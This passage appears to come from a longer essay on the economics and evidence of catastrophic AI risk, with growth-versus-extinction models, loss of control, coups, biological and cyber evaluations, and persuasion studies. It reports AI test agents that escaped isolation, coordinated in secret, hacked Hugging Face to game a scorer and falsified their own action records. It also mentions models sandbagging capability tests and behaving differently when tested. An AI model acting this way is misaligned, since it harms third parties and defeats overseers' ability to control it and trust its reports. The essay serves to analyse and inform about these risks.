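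Gan uses a scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which developing AI at full speed has a 75% chance of ending in an irreversible loss of human control. In one alternative, an AI company first devotes all its computing power to safety research for up to a year, then follows its original path of development. Its computing power doubles every six months, so after a year's delay it needs only an eighth of that power to repeat the path, instead of half, and can use the rest for more safety research.

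Under this plan, the chance of catastrophe falls to 8% even if safety research is only just productive enough to keep monthly risk below a fixed ceiling. Customers lose 13% of the value of the services they would have received over five years. These numbers come from the AI Futures Project's judgements, and nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the chance of catastrophe. If the research were entirely unproductive, the year's delay would only add risk.

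Gan's result is consistent with Trammell and Aschenbrenner's mathematics. In their first model, safety depends only on the level of technology, so waiting brings no gain. In Gan's model, researchers can make a given level of AI safer if they have more time before reaching it. The disagreement over pausing AI development is therefore partly about how much useful safety work people can do before building more capable systems.

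### Is this a time of perils?

The argument that acceleration makes survival more likely requires the hazard rate to fall eventually. Carl Sagan used "time of perils" for a period in which humanity can destroy itself but is not yet secure. Derek Parfit and Toby Ord made similar claims. If they are right, the danger is temporary, and surviving the next few centuries could give humanity a very long future.

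The philosopher David Thorstad argues that much of the case for reducing existential risk depends on the claim that risk will be much lower in later centuries. Suppose every century is equally valuable and carries a 20% risk of extinction. The expected value of the future is then four centuries, because (1 − 0.2)/0.2 = 4, and removing all of this century's risk would add only one more. If the risk instead fell to 0.1% per century after this one, surviving this century would be worth about 1,000 centuries, and removing its 20% risk would add about 200.

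Thorstad objects that people have mostly asserted the time of perils hypothesis without defending it strongly. Technology has probably raised existential risk so far, and there is no obvious reason why the trend should reverse. In the slides for a January 2025 talk, *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) agree that people have defended the idea "surprisingly little, for its importance", and they offer the Kuznets curve as a defence.

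According to a forum *Summary* of his *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad also objected that the original version of the curve tied risk to consumption, although the growth of technology is a more plausible source of the worst dangers. Aschenbrenner cautioned in the original draft that a catastrophe might be impossible to avert if economic scale strongly increased the danger and safety research had rapidly diminishing returns.

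Trammell and Aschenbrenner reply that their current model is robust to Thorstad's criticism, because the hazard rate now rises directly with technology unless society gives up a larger share of its potential consumption. But part of the old problem remains. The model assumes that β is larger than α, so a society can always reduce the hazard rate by keeping its consumption constant and spending all its new wealth on safety. This seems reasonable for dangerous industrial products, which a rich society can afford to ban. It is less certain for knowledge such as a recipe for a pathogen, which may remain dangerous even if nobody consumes anything that depends on it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner answer that if no amount of new wealth could lower the hazard rate, a catastrophe would be unavoidable and the speed of development could not change its probability.

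Current safety spending does not show whether existential risk will follow a Kuznets curve, rising at first and then falling as society gets richer. Ord estimated that the world spent about $100 million a year specifically on reducing existential risk as of 2020. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think this greatly understates the true effort, because it leaves out regulations that restrict consumption and safety measures with other purposes. Even if spending is very low now, society could still become more careful as it gets richer. In their basic simulation, safety spending does not begin until about 2049.

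## How much catastrophic risk the gains from growth could justify

Most people want to become richer and healthier as well as survive, so they might accept some danger rather than choose the safest pace of development. Economists' estimates of how much extinction risk the gains from AI could justify range from almost none to above 90%. The estimates differ mainly because economists make different assumptions about how much people gain from extra wealth and how highly they value their lives.

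### Jones's AI dilemma

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, a working paper that a journal published in 2024, imagines a planner who decides how many years, T, to run a powerful AI. The AI makes consumption grow at a rate g, but each year it has a probability δ of killing everyone. The planner chooses T to maximise expected welfare:

e^(−δT) × u(c₀e^(gT)) × N/ρ

The first term is the chance of survival. The second is u, the wellbeing a person gets from a year of consumption. Consumption starts at c₀ and has grown to c₀e^(gT) by the time the AI stops. The population, N, and the discount rate, ρ, both scale the gains and losses equally, so they do not affect the choice. The simplifying assumptions are that all the growth and risk happen at once, survivors keep their new level of consumption forever, and death counts as zero wellbeing.

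Another year of AI is worthwhile while the extra growth is worth more than the lives it endangers. The planner therefore stops when:

v(c) = g/δ

Here v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. A typical American estimate of the value of a 40-year-old's life is $10 million, or $250,000 for each of 40 remaining years. Average consumption is about $40,000 a year, so v is now about 6. Jones assumes that AI would raise growth to 10% a year, five times the American average of the past 150 years. If δ is 1%, g/δ is 10, and the planner runs the AI until v rises from 6 to 10.

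How long wellbeing, v, takes to reach 10 depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. With log utility (γ = 1), each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. If today's consumption is 1, v is 6 + ln(c), where c is consumption, and it reaches 10 when people are 55 times richer. That takes 40 years, and the chance of extinction over that time is 1 − e^(−0.4), or about 33%. The gamble raises expected wellbeing, because a 67% chance of 10 gives an expected value of 6.7, compared with a certain 6 without it.

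With γ = 2, wellbeing is 7 − 1/c. It is still 6 today, but it can never exceed 7, however rich people become. The value of a year of life is 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when consumption has risen by 57%. The planner stops the AI at that point, after 4.5 years, and accepts a risk of about 4%. Running the AI for 40 years would offer a 67% chance of a wellbeing just under 7, for an expected wellbeing of 4.7, which is less than today's 6.

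The answer is also very sensitive to δ. At 2% a year, g/δ is 5, which is below 6, so the planner never turns the AI on, even with log utility. The threshold is 10% divided by 6, or about 1.7% a year. Nobody can estimate the risk precisely enough to say whether it is above or below that threshold, and Jones describes his two values as "completely made up".

### Why longer lives change the answer

In a second model, introducing the AI carries a one-time risk of extinction, and the planner compares introducing it with ordinary growth of 2% a year. The table gives the highest risk the planner would accept.

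| Curvature (γ) | 10% growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost log) | 35% | 93.4% | 57.2% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

When γ is 2, even infinite consumption would raise wellbeing only from 6 to 7, which could justify at most a one-in-seven risk. The limit in the table is half as high because ordinary growth would eventually bring much of the same gain.

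Unlike extra consumption, an extra year of life doesn't lose its value as people get richer. Jones supposes that AI cuts the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year, which raises life expectancy from 100 years to 200. In the model, this lowers the rate at which the planner discounts future wellbeing from 2% to 1.5%. A constant stream of wellbeing is then worth a third more, which would justify a risk of extinction of up to 25% even without extra growth.

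Part of this gain comes from a larger population, because the model keeps the birth rate fixed while fewer people die. The high limits also apply to a choice between using the AI now and never using it. Jones notes that it may be better to wait until further work can no longer reduce the risk. If waiting a decade made the AI much safer, humanity could still get most of the medical benefits without taking a one-in-four chance of extinction.

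### How much to spend on reducing the risk

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, assumes that somebody will develop advanced AI anyway and asks how much society should pay to make it safer. He starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than the annual GDP per person of about $85,000.

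His baseline makes these assumptions:

- Without spending on safety, there is a 1% chance of extinction at the end of ten years.
- Spending can remove at most half of that risk.
- Spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the removable part.
- The curvature of utility is 2.
- The welfare of future generations counts for nothing.

In this case, optimal spending in the model is 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade. If the initial risk is 0.5%, it is 8.3%. When Jones draws the uncertain values at random from wide ranges, optimal spending averages more than 8% of GDP and is at least 1% in most cases. In most of the exceptions, the risk is low and spending does little to reduce it.

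The 15.8% figure seems too high for the assumptions behind it. Spending a whole year's GDP would cut each person's risk of death by a quarter of a percentage point, which at $10 million a life is worth $25,000, far less than the cost of $85,000 per person. Even the first dollars spent, which reduce the risk most, would return only about 40 cents each. The March 2025 draft appears to use ten years of spending to calculate the reduction in risk, but only one year to calculate the cost.

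With ten years of costs included, the best level of spending in the baseline is zero. An initial risk of about 2.6% would justify spending 1% of GDP a year, and a risk of 5% would justify about 8%. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers, whose median estimates of existential risk from AI were 5% or 10%, depending on the question. His case for large spending therefore holds if the researchers' estimates are right, but not at the 1% risk he chose to be conservative. He told Gilson (2026), in an article for Stanford's business school, that he could not give the exact right number.

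### Growiec and Prettner's stricter limits

P(doom) is an informal term for the probability that AI causes human extinction. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) calculates how much of this risk a planner would accept in exchange for faster growth. It considers an AI that can do all economically valuable work and takes over the main decisions in society. Growth rises from 1.75% to 30% a year if the AI's goals match human ones, and everyone dies at once if they do not. With a utility curvature of 1.5 and a discount rate of 3%, the planner accepts a risk of at most 0.28%. The limit is about 45% with log utility and about 1 in 87,000 with a curvature of 2.

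These limits are so strict because of the high value placed on life as well as curvature. Curvature alone is not enough, since Jones's planner accepts a 4.9% risk when γ is 2. Growiec and Prettner measure consumption as a multiple of the subsistence level, and their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that level. In their main case, a year of life is then worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with six in Jones's model. If they had used Jones's value of life and kept their other settings, the limit of 0.28% would have been about 16%.

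They also examine a danger that builds up after the AI takes over. The hazard rate rises with the logarithm of consumption, so it rises linearly when consumption grows exponentially, and extinction is eventually certain. With a curvature of 1.5 or 2, the planner rejects the AI unless the link between consumption and risk is too weak for the calculation to detect. In a milder version, the hazard rate levels off at a ceiling, and in the main case the planner accepts the AI only if the ceiling is no more than about 0.009% a year.

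The AI in these cases never spends anything on safety, because its goals were fixed before anyone discovered the danger. The result therefore differs greatly from Trammell and Aschenbrenner's, in which a planner sees the hazard and gives up consumption to reduce it. Together, the two papers suggest that the ability to respond to danger matters more than whether growth creates it.

Growiec and Prettner also calculate that a planner with log utility would give up 87.5% of consumption every year, forever, to avoid a 10% chance of immediate extinction. An economy growing at 30% a year would make up this loss in about seven years, so it is less drastic than it sounds. With Jones's value of life, the planner would still give up about 80%.

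### Clancy's break-even risk for science

Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, considers scientific research as a whole, with engineered pandemics as the main danger. He compares the world as it is with one in which science stops for a year. The pause delays dangerous biotechnology by a year but leaves later generations slightly poorer and less healthy.

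He introduces the trade-off with a parent who cares about a child and a grandchild. A year of science raises the grandchild's lifetime welfare by about 0.125% through higher income and 0.261% through longer life. It also exposes the family to one more year of dangerous biotechnology, which adds a chance d that the child dies. If the child dies, the grandchild is never born, so the expected loss is 2d lifetimes. This loss equals the gain when 2d = 0.386%, so d is about 0.19%.

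Clancy's fuller model, covering the whole world population and allowing 74 years for discoveries to benefit the average person, gives a break-even value of 0.1545% a year. A more realistic treatment of health lowers it to 0.1315%. For comparison, Covid-19 killed about 0.1% of the world's population in 2021. Clancy estimates the actual extra annual death rate from answers in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, getting 0.0021% from the superforecasters and 0.0385% from the biosecurity experts. Both are well below break-even, although only 14 biosecurity experts took part.

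These figures leave out the possibility that a pandemic ends civilisation. Including it requires valuing the distant future, which Clancy measures in years of the present world's total welfare. In his more realistic model, a year of science is worth only about eight days of that welfare on the experts' forecasts. The experts' answers also imply a 0.0229% annual chance of extinction. If the distant future is worth 95 years of present welfare, the expected loss from that risk is also about eight days, so a pause in science would be better if the future is worth more than that. On the superforecasters' much lower estimate of extinction risk, the distant future would have to be worth more than about 19,000 years for a pause to be better.

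Pausing science helps only if it delays the danger. If the knowledge that creates the danger is already published, a pause would lose the benefits of science without making anyone safer. Clancy also assumes that the dangerous period lasts until some larger change ends it, so starting it a year earlier adds a year of exposure. If science is what ends that period, faster progress might shorten it.

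### Whether future generations count

In Jones's models, a 10% chance that everyone dies is as bad as the certain death of 10% of the population, because each person has the same chance of dying in both cases. Many people think extinction is worse, since it also prevents all later generations from existing. Growiec and Prettner add that people can have children to offset the risk of individual deaths, but nobody can do so after extinction.

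Giving more weight to the future can make the planner more cautious or less. In Jones's case of infinite consumption with γ at 2, a lower discount rate reduces the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1%. If AI also halves the death rate, the same change raises the acceptable risk from 30.4% to 91.2%, because the longer lives benefit every later generation. The second result depends on AI being the only way to achieve longer lives. If later generations could develop life-extending medicine by safer means, extinction would deprive them of those benefits too.

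Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, argue that democratic governments cannot base policy on the interests of all future people, because doing so would justify extreme sacrifices by people alive now. They think ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which counts mainly the present generation, already supports spending much more on preventing catastrophes. How much more spending is justified depends on how effectively it reduces risk, as the problem with Jones's baseline shows.

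### Who may accept the risk

The models use a single planner, but people would accept different levels of risk depending on how much they consume. With γ at 2, Jones's formula gives a v of 2.5 for someone who consumes half the American average and 13 for someone who consumes twice the average. If AI would bring 10% growth, the first person would start using it at any risk below 4% a year, and the second only below about 0.8%. Poorer people have more to gain from growth, at least if they receive a fair share of it, which is an assumption built into the model.

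People cannot each choose how much extinction risk to bear. Growiec and Prettner expect a few political leaders and heads of AI companies to make that decision, and suspect that these people are unusually willing to take existential risks. Competition might also push them to go ahead against their own judgement. Even if a cost-benefit calculation shows that the average person gains from a gamble, that does not give a company the right to impose it on people who would refuse.

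### Weitzman's thick tails

In a 2009 paper on catastrophic climate change, Martin Weitzman raised a more basic objection to such calculations. A probability distribution has a thick tail if the probability of a loss falls only slowly as the loss gets larger. Suppose a loss ten times as large is only ten times less likely. Each tenfold step then adds the same amount to the expected loss, and the total has no limit. If a loss ten times as large were a hundred times less likely, the total would be finite.

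Weitzman argued that thick tails arise naturally when people have little data, because they are uncertain about the size of the risk as well as the outcome. In his model, wellbeing also falls without limit as consumption approaches zero. Together, these assumptions imply that society should pay an unlimited amount to protect future consumption, a result he called the dismal theorem. He recognised that limiting the loss assigned to the end of civilisation would make this amount finite, but the amount would then depend heavily on the limit chosen.

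William Nordhaus replied that the theorem holds only if the tail is thick enough, wellbeing can fall without limit, and society cannot learn about the danger and correct its policies in time. He also thought the assumption about wellbeing was unrealistic. It would require people to spend trillions of dollars on deflecting an asteroid, however small the chance of a collision, but people accept tiny risks of disaster all the time.

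Jones, Growiec and Prettner all avoid infinite losses by setting the wellbeing of the dead at zero. Their results depend on how far above zero they set the wellbeing of the living, which is why the same 30% growth can justify a risk of 0.28% or 16%. Nordhaus's point about learning is weaker for sudden extinction than for climate change, because nobody would be left to correct the policy.

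## AI as a hazard of its own and as a multiplier of others

Jones, Growiec and Prettner assign a probability to AI killing everyone but say little about how it might do so. AI could contribute to a global catastrophe in two ways. It could be a hazard of its own by escaping human control, giving a few people lasting power over everyone else, or gradually leaving most people with little influence over their societies. It could also multiply other hazards by helping more people to make biological weapons, break into computer systems or manipulate the public. These two kinds of risk call for different precautions. A company can reduce misuse by restricting who can use its AI, but the restriction does not help if the company itself cannot control the AI, and it could concentrate power further.

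### Loss of control

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines loss of control as a situation where one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. For this to happen, the systems would need the ability to undermine human control, a tendency to use that ability, and enough access to important computers or institutions to do serious harm.

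The tendency could arise without anybody intending it. Developers train AI models instead of writing their behaviour line by line, so they cannot fully predict what goals a model will pursue. Sometimes they reward the wrong thing. In one experiment, feedback made AI systems better at convincing people that their answers were correct without improving the answers. A model can also draw the wrong lesson from good examples. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place, and when they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location.

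An error over a misplaced coin is harmless, but the same kind of error could be dangerous in a highly capable system. Almost any long-term goal is easier to achieve with more money, computing power and access, and a system cannot achieve its goal once people shut it down. A capable system with almost any long-term goal could therefore have reason to gain resources and resist shutdown.

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith divided this argument into six steps and estimated the probability of each by 2070, given the earlier ones.

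| Step | Probability, given the earlier steps |
|---|---|
| Developers can affordably build AI with advanced skills that makes and carries out plans | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build and deploy it | 80% |
| Making such AI safe is much harder than making unsafe AI that is still attractive to deploy | 40% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
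| Almost all of humanity permanently loses power to them | 40% |
| This outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying these figures gives about 5%, though Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. Setting the first two figures to 100% would raise the product to only about 10%, while doubling both 40% figures instead would raise it to about 21%.

The fifth step is probably the weakest. If AI caused a trillion dollars of damage, governments and companies would notice, and they could switch off the computers it ran on unless it had spread to machines they could not find or reach. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged that existing systems could not do this. Agents lost track of long tasks, and models could not reliably complete key steps in copying themselves to new computers.

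However, it may be hard to tell when this changes. In some experiments, models scored lower than usual on capability tests after researchers told them that high scores would lead to restrictions. Models can also sometimes detect that they are being tested, so they may behave differently in ordinary use.

### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI escaped the company's control for several days. An agent is an AI model that uses software tools to carry out tasks on its own. OpenAI was measuring how well some of its models could exploit software flaws, and it meant to isolate the agents from the internet and from each other. The agents got around both restrictions and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran their own code on 41 of its servers and gained full control of at least one, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks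 before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

OpenAI invited three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI safety, to investigate. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

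The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and some of these 198 may have been impossible. These made up 22% of the tasks but 93% of those discussed on the board, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Within hours, the agents had found a way to produce the required answers without solving the tasks, but their written reasoning shows that they expected the scorer to reject answers obtained this way. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check for this, so the attack could not have improved their results.

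Many agents recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned task, but joined anyway. At least 7% of the agents whose records Wijk and colleagues examined also falsified part of the record of their own actions. All the cases the researchers found were small tests, and the stated purpose was always to fool the scorer, not people.

OpenAI had not planned for agents from separate tests to pool their work, although there had been early signs. One agent left a note for others on 12 May, and an internal team noticed the messages and some forbidden internet access later that month. When the same activity caused an outage in early July, the leaders who handled it did not know about the message board or understand its importance. Staff closed the flaws they knew about and testing resumed, but by 8 July agents had set up a new board.

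OpenAI learned of the attack about a week after it happened, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). Hugging Face disclosed a breach on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether any OpenAI data was affected. OpenAI did not find out until 20 July that its own agents were responsible. This was 69 days after the first message, far less than the 44 years it took to recognise the danger of CFCs, but the main attack had lasted only about three days.

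The incident was not a loss of control as defined above, because Hugging Face could cut off the agents' access and OpenAI could stop the tests. It does support one part of the argument about power-seeking, since the agents broke into other people's computers as a means to an unrelated goal. It is much weaker evidence about how often this would happen in ordinary use, because OpenAI had reduced the usual safeguards, the assigned tasks involved hacking, and the agents had unusually large amounts of computing power to use on problems that might have had no solution.

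The independent inquiry also had limits. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI tools to analyse the records, though they describe these tools as often unreliable. They did not study how training had produced the behaviour or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. Axios reports that two other AI developers, Anthropic and Meta, said in the following weeks that their models had also hacked real systems during testing.

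### Concentration of power

AI could also cause a catastrophe by working exactly as its owners intend. Rulers have always needed soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to cooperate. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could remove this check. For the result to be a global catastrophe, events would have to go roughly as follows:

1. A government or company obtains AI that can replace most of the people whose cooperation it needs.
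2. The AI obeys a few leaders, either openly or because somebody has secretly trained it to.
3. These leaders use it to seize power or to ignore courts and elections.
4. Their control spreads across the world and nobody can remove them.

The last step, from a national takeover to a global catastrophe, is the weakest. A dictatorship in one country would be a disaster for its people, but it would become a global catastrophe only if its leaders could also overcome rival states. They would need a large and lasting lead in AI to do that, but OpenAI expects many models from other developers, including freely available ones, to match the capabilities of its July agents soon. A national takeover would require a smaller lead, because a president who already commands the army could replace soldiers and officials with AI even if other countries had equally good systems.

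### Gradual displacement

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes a slower process in which people lose influence without an AI rebellion or a coup. Companies and governments that use AI for more of their work outcompete those that rely on people. As human labour loses its value, workers can no longer gain much by striking, and governments come to depend on taxes from AI companies instead of taxes on wages. Institutions then have less reason to serve ordinary people. No company or country can easily reverse the process alone, because it would fall behind the others.

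There is some evidence for the early stages. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study in which doctors' ability to detect tumours without AI fell by about 6% after they had used it for several months. In a randomised experiment with 2,784 people, participants were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when doing so took extra effort. These studies show that people can lose skills or check AI poorly, which is far less than losing political power. National studies from Denmark and the United States have found no clear effect of AI on total employment.

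The weakest step in the argument is the claim that people who lose economic value also lose political influence. Retired people produce little, but they vote, and many governments pay close attention to them. But governments funded by oil revenue instead of taxes are often less accountable to their citizens. Norway is an exception, but it had strong democratic institutions before it found oil. If the comparison between oil and AI holds, countries with weak institutions would be the first at risk.

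### Biological weapons

AI could multiply other risks by raising both the number of people with access to a dangerous capability and each person's chance of success, the two quantities in the earlier calculation of risk from many actors. The best direct evidence on biology comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), a randomised trial with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. Of these, 77 could use the internet and leading AI models, with the companies' filters for dangerous biology questions turned off, and the other 76 could use the internet without AI. The participants worked for eight weeks on laboratory tasks that resemble the main steps in making a virus.

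The main outcome was completion of the three core tasks. In the AI group 5.2% succeeded, compared with 6.6% of the others, a difference that chance could easily explain. Only nine people succeeded, so the trial could reliably detect only a large effect, roughly a tripling of the success rate. The result is compatible with anything from a fall of about three-quarters in that rate to a 2.6-fold increase.

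Other measures were more favourable to AI. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference close to statistical significance. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. The researchers also combined all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.6 times. They chose this analysis after seeing the results, so it deserves less weight than the main outcome. Models often gave wrong answers on the more technical tasks, and participants in both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

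AI companies had already taken a more cautious view of the same generation of models. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training to make biological or similar weapons. Two months later, OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as having "High" capability in biology, although it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm. Both companies took the same approach with their later flagship models that year.

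These decisions are consistent with the trial, because a company may be unable to rule out a danger that a small experiment fails to detect. The trial also covered only beginners. AI might help trained biologists more, since they could recognise its mistakes and would already have the manual skills the participants lacked. The models tested are now more than a year old, so the result is a poor guide to what current models can do.

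### Cyberattacks

The evidence that AI can carry out complex attacks is stronger for attacks on computer systems, which require no manual skill. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports a significant improvement over earlier models in simulated multi-step attacks. According to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*, it was the first model to take over an entire simulated company network, a 32-step attack that it completed in 3 of 10 attempts.

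In May, AISI tested a newer version, which succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that this version also completed a second simulation in 3 of 10 attempts, which no earlier model had done. With only ten attempts per version, the rise from three successes to six on the first simulation could be due to chance. The successes on the second simulation are better evidence of progress.

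The simulated networks had no active defenders or security monitoring. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* notes that AISI also gave the model access to the network and explicitly told it to attack. The tests therefore did not show that the model could reliably break into a well-defended company. The July breach provides some of the missing evidence, because OpenAI's agents broke into a real company that nobody had told them to attack. But hundreds of agents took part, with far more computing power than most criminals could afford.

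AISI has twice raised its estimate of how fast these capabilities grow, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. In November 2025, it estimated that they doubled every eight months, or grew about 2.8-fold a year. By February 2026, it estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months, or about 5.9-fold growth a year. The newest models exceeded even that trend, but nobody yet knows whether they mark a lasting acceleration or a single jump.

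To kill hundreds of millions of people, a cyberattack would probably have to disable essential services across many countries for a long time. AISI's results concern the ability to break into systems and provide no evidence about whether an attacker could prevent repairs.

### Persuasion

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, and rated it again. The table shows how much further opinions moved than they did after a neutral chat about something else.

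| Persuader | Average change in opinion (points) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | About 13 to 14 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, had helped to choose the topics and could win prizes of up to £1,000. For the coaching, they practised against the AI and studied what it would have said in their place, but they still did not catch up with it.

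The AI's advantage came mostly from speed. It wrote about 294 words per message almost instantly, whereas the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants mostly could not tell which claims were false.

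The fourth experiment measured behaviour by letting participants donate any part of a £1 bonus to charity after a conversation. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence and professional canvassers by about 7 pence.

Most of the change in opinion faded. Among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The conversations typically lasted about 14 minutes, and the participants were paid survey volunteers. If a campaign got 5% of the public to have one such conversation, the lasting change averaged over the whole public would be about 0.1 points. Repeated conversations might do more, but nobody has tested this.

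AI persuasion would contribute to a catastrophe mainly by strengthening other dangers. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that a few companies could gain influence even if everybody had equal access to their models, because the companies decide which positions the models argue for. Such influence could help leaders take power without a coup. An AI system with harmful goals might also persuade the people who are supposed to supervise it. But cheap persuasion could also help small groups compete with richer opponents.

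### How AI differs from nuclear technology

AI is harder to contain than nuclear weapons, its usual comparison, partly because AI models are easy to copy. Each bomb needs its own plutonium or highly enriched uranium, but a trained model is a computer file that anyone who has it can duplicate at almost no cost. A thief can copy a model and leave the original in place, which makes the theft harder to notice than a missing warhead. Once a company publishes a model for anyone to download, it cannot recall the copies.

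AI is also much more general than nuclear technology and has more commercial value. The same model can find a security flaw for a company that wants to fix it or a criminal who wants to exploit it, so inspectors cannot identify a dangerous model as easily as they can count warheads. Companies want to sell AI to as many customers as possible, and a government that restricts it gives up benefits across the whole economy. Nuclear power has civilian value as well, but a reactor cannot be used as a bomb, and inspectors can monitor its fuel.

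These contrasts can be overstated. Copying a model is cheap, but training one and running thousands of agents require advanced chips and a lot of electricity. Governments could monitor large data centres, much as they monitor uranium enrichment. Monitoring would be a less lasting control on AI than on nuclear weapons, because better chips and methods keep reducing the cost of a given AI capability, while physics fixes the minimum amount of plutonium a bomb needs.

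The comparison between AI and nuclear weapons is weakest on evidence of danger. The bombing of Hiroshima showed in 1945 what nuclear weapons could do, while the case for catastrophic AI risk still relies on reasoning about systems that do not yet exist. Experience with nuclear weapons also offers little guidance on AI systems that choose their own targets, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked a company that nobody had told them to attack.

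### The case against catastrophic AI risk

Experts disagree widely about the risk of humans losing control of AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records that some find human extinction plausible, while others think AI will never develop the necessary capabilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters.

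A newer survey gives higher probabilities, but for a much lower threshold of harm. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts on 24 kinds of AI risk over the period 2025 to 2030. On average, the experts put the chance of catastrophic harm from dangerous AI capabilities at 21.5% if current practices continued. Even with practical safety measures, they put the chance of such harm from concentrated power above 10%. But "catastrophic" here could mean a million deaths or losses of $100 billion, about 0.1% of the world's annual output, so these are not estimates of global catastrophic risk.

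*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes one of the most developed sceptical arguments about catastrophic risk from AI. It distinguishes what an AI can do from the power people give it. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that organisations adopt new technology slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous, so there should be time to find and correct problems. They also argue that people can control an AI without understanding it perfectly, by limiting its access, monitoring it and checking its work, as they do with other systems that sometimes fail.

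Much of the evidence from 2026 fits this view. Beginners with AI were no more likely than those without it to complete all three core biology tasks, although they got further through most of the steps. Most of the persuasive effect faded within months, and the July breach led to no reported deaths. Sceptics can also object that supporters of the catastrophic view treat every small failure as a warning of a larger one, so almost no event could count against their view.

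However, the July breach weakens the argument from slow adoption. OpenAI's agents did their damage during testing, before any customer had adopted the main model involved. This is a form of transition risk that customers' caution does not protect against. Monitoring also failed to stop the attack in progress. Sceptics could answer that better security would have prevented the breach, and that companies will now improve it, as they usually do after an accident.

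That answer depends on whether small failures will continue to precede large ones and companies will learn from the small ones. The July breach gives some support to both sides. This limited failure exposed weaknesses while OpenAI could still correct them, but OpenAI had seen signs of the same behaviour in May and had not understood them.

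## AI as a cause of faster discovery

AI could also create new hazards indirectly, by speeding up research in every field. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that once AI can do the work of human researchers, the world will probably make a century of technological progress in less than a decade. Hazards that would otherwise have emerged over a century would then emerge within a few years of each other.

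"Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" illustrates how much AI could speed up discovery by imagining the events of 1925 to 2025 compressed into ten years. Physicists discover nuclear fission in mid-1926 and test an atomic bomb about 200 days later. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours. People would still think and negotiate at their usual speed, so for them it would be like living through the real century while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations over Cuba, believed that a 24-hour deadline would have led the American government to a much riskier decision.

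### How research effort could multiply

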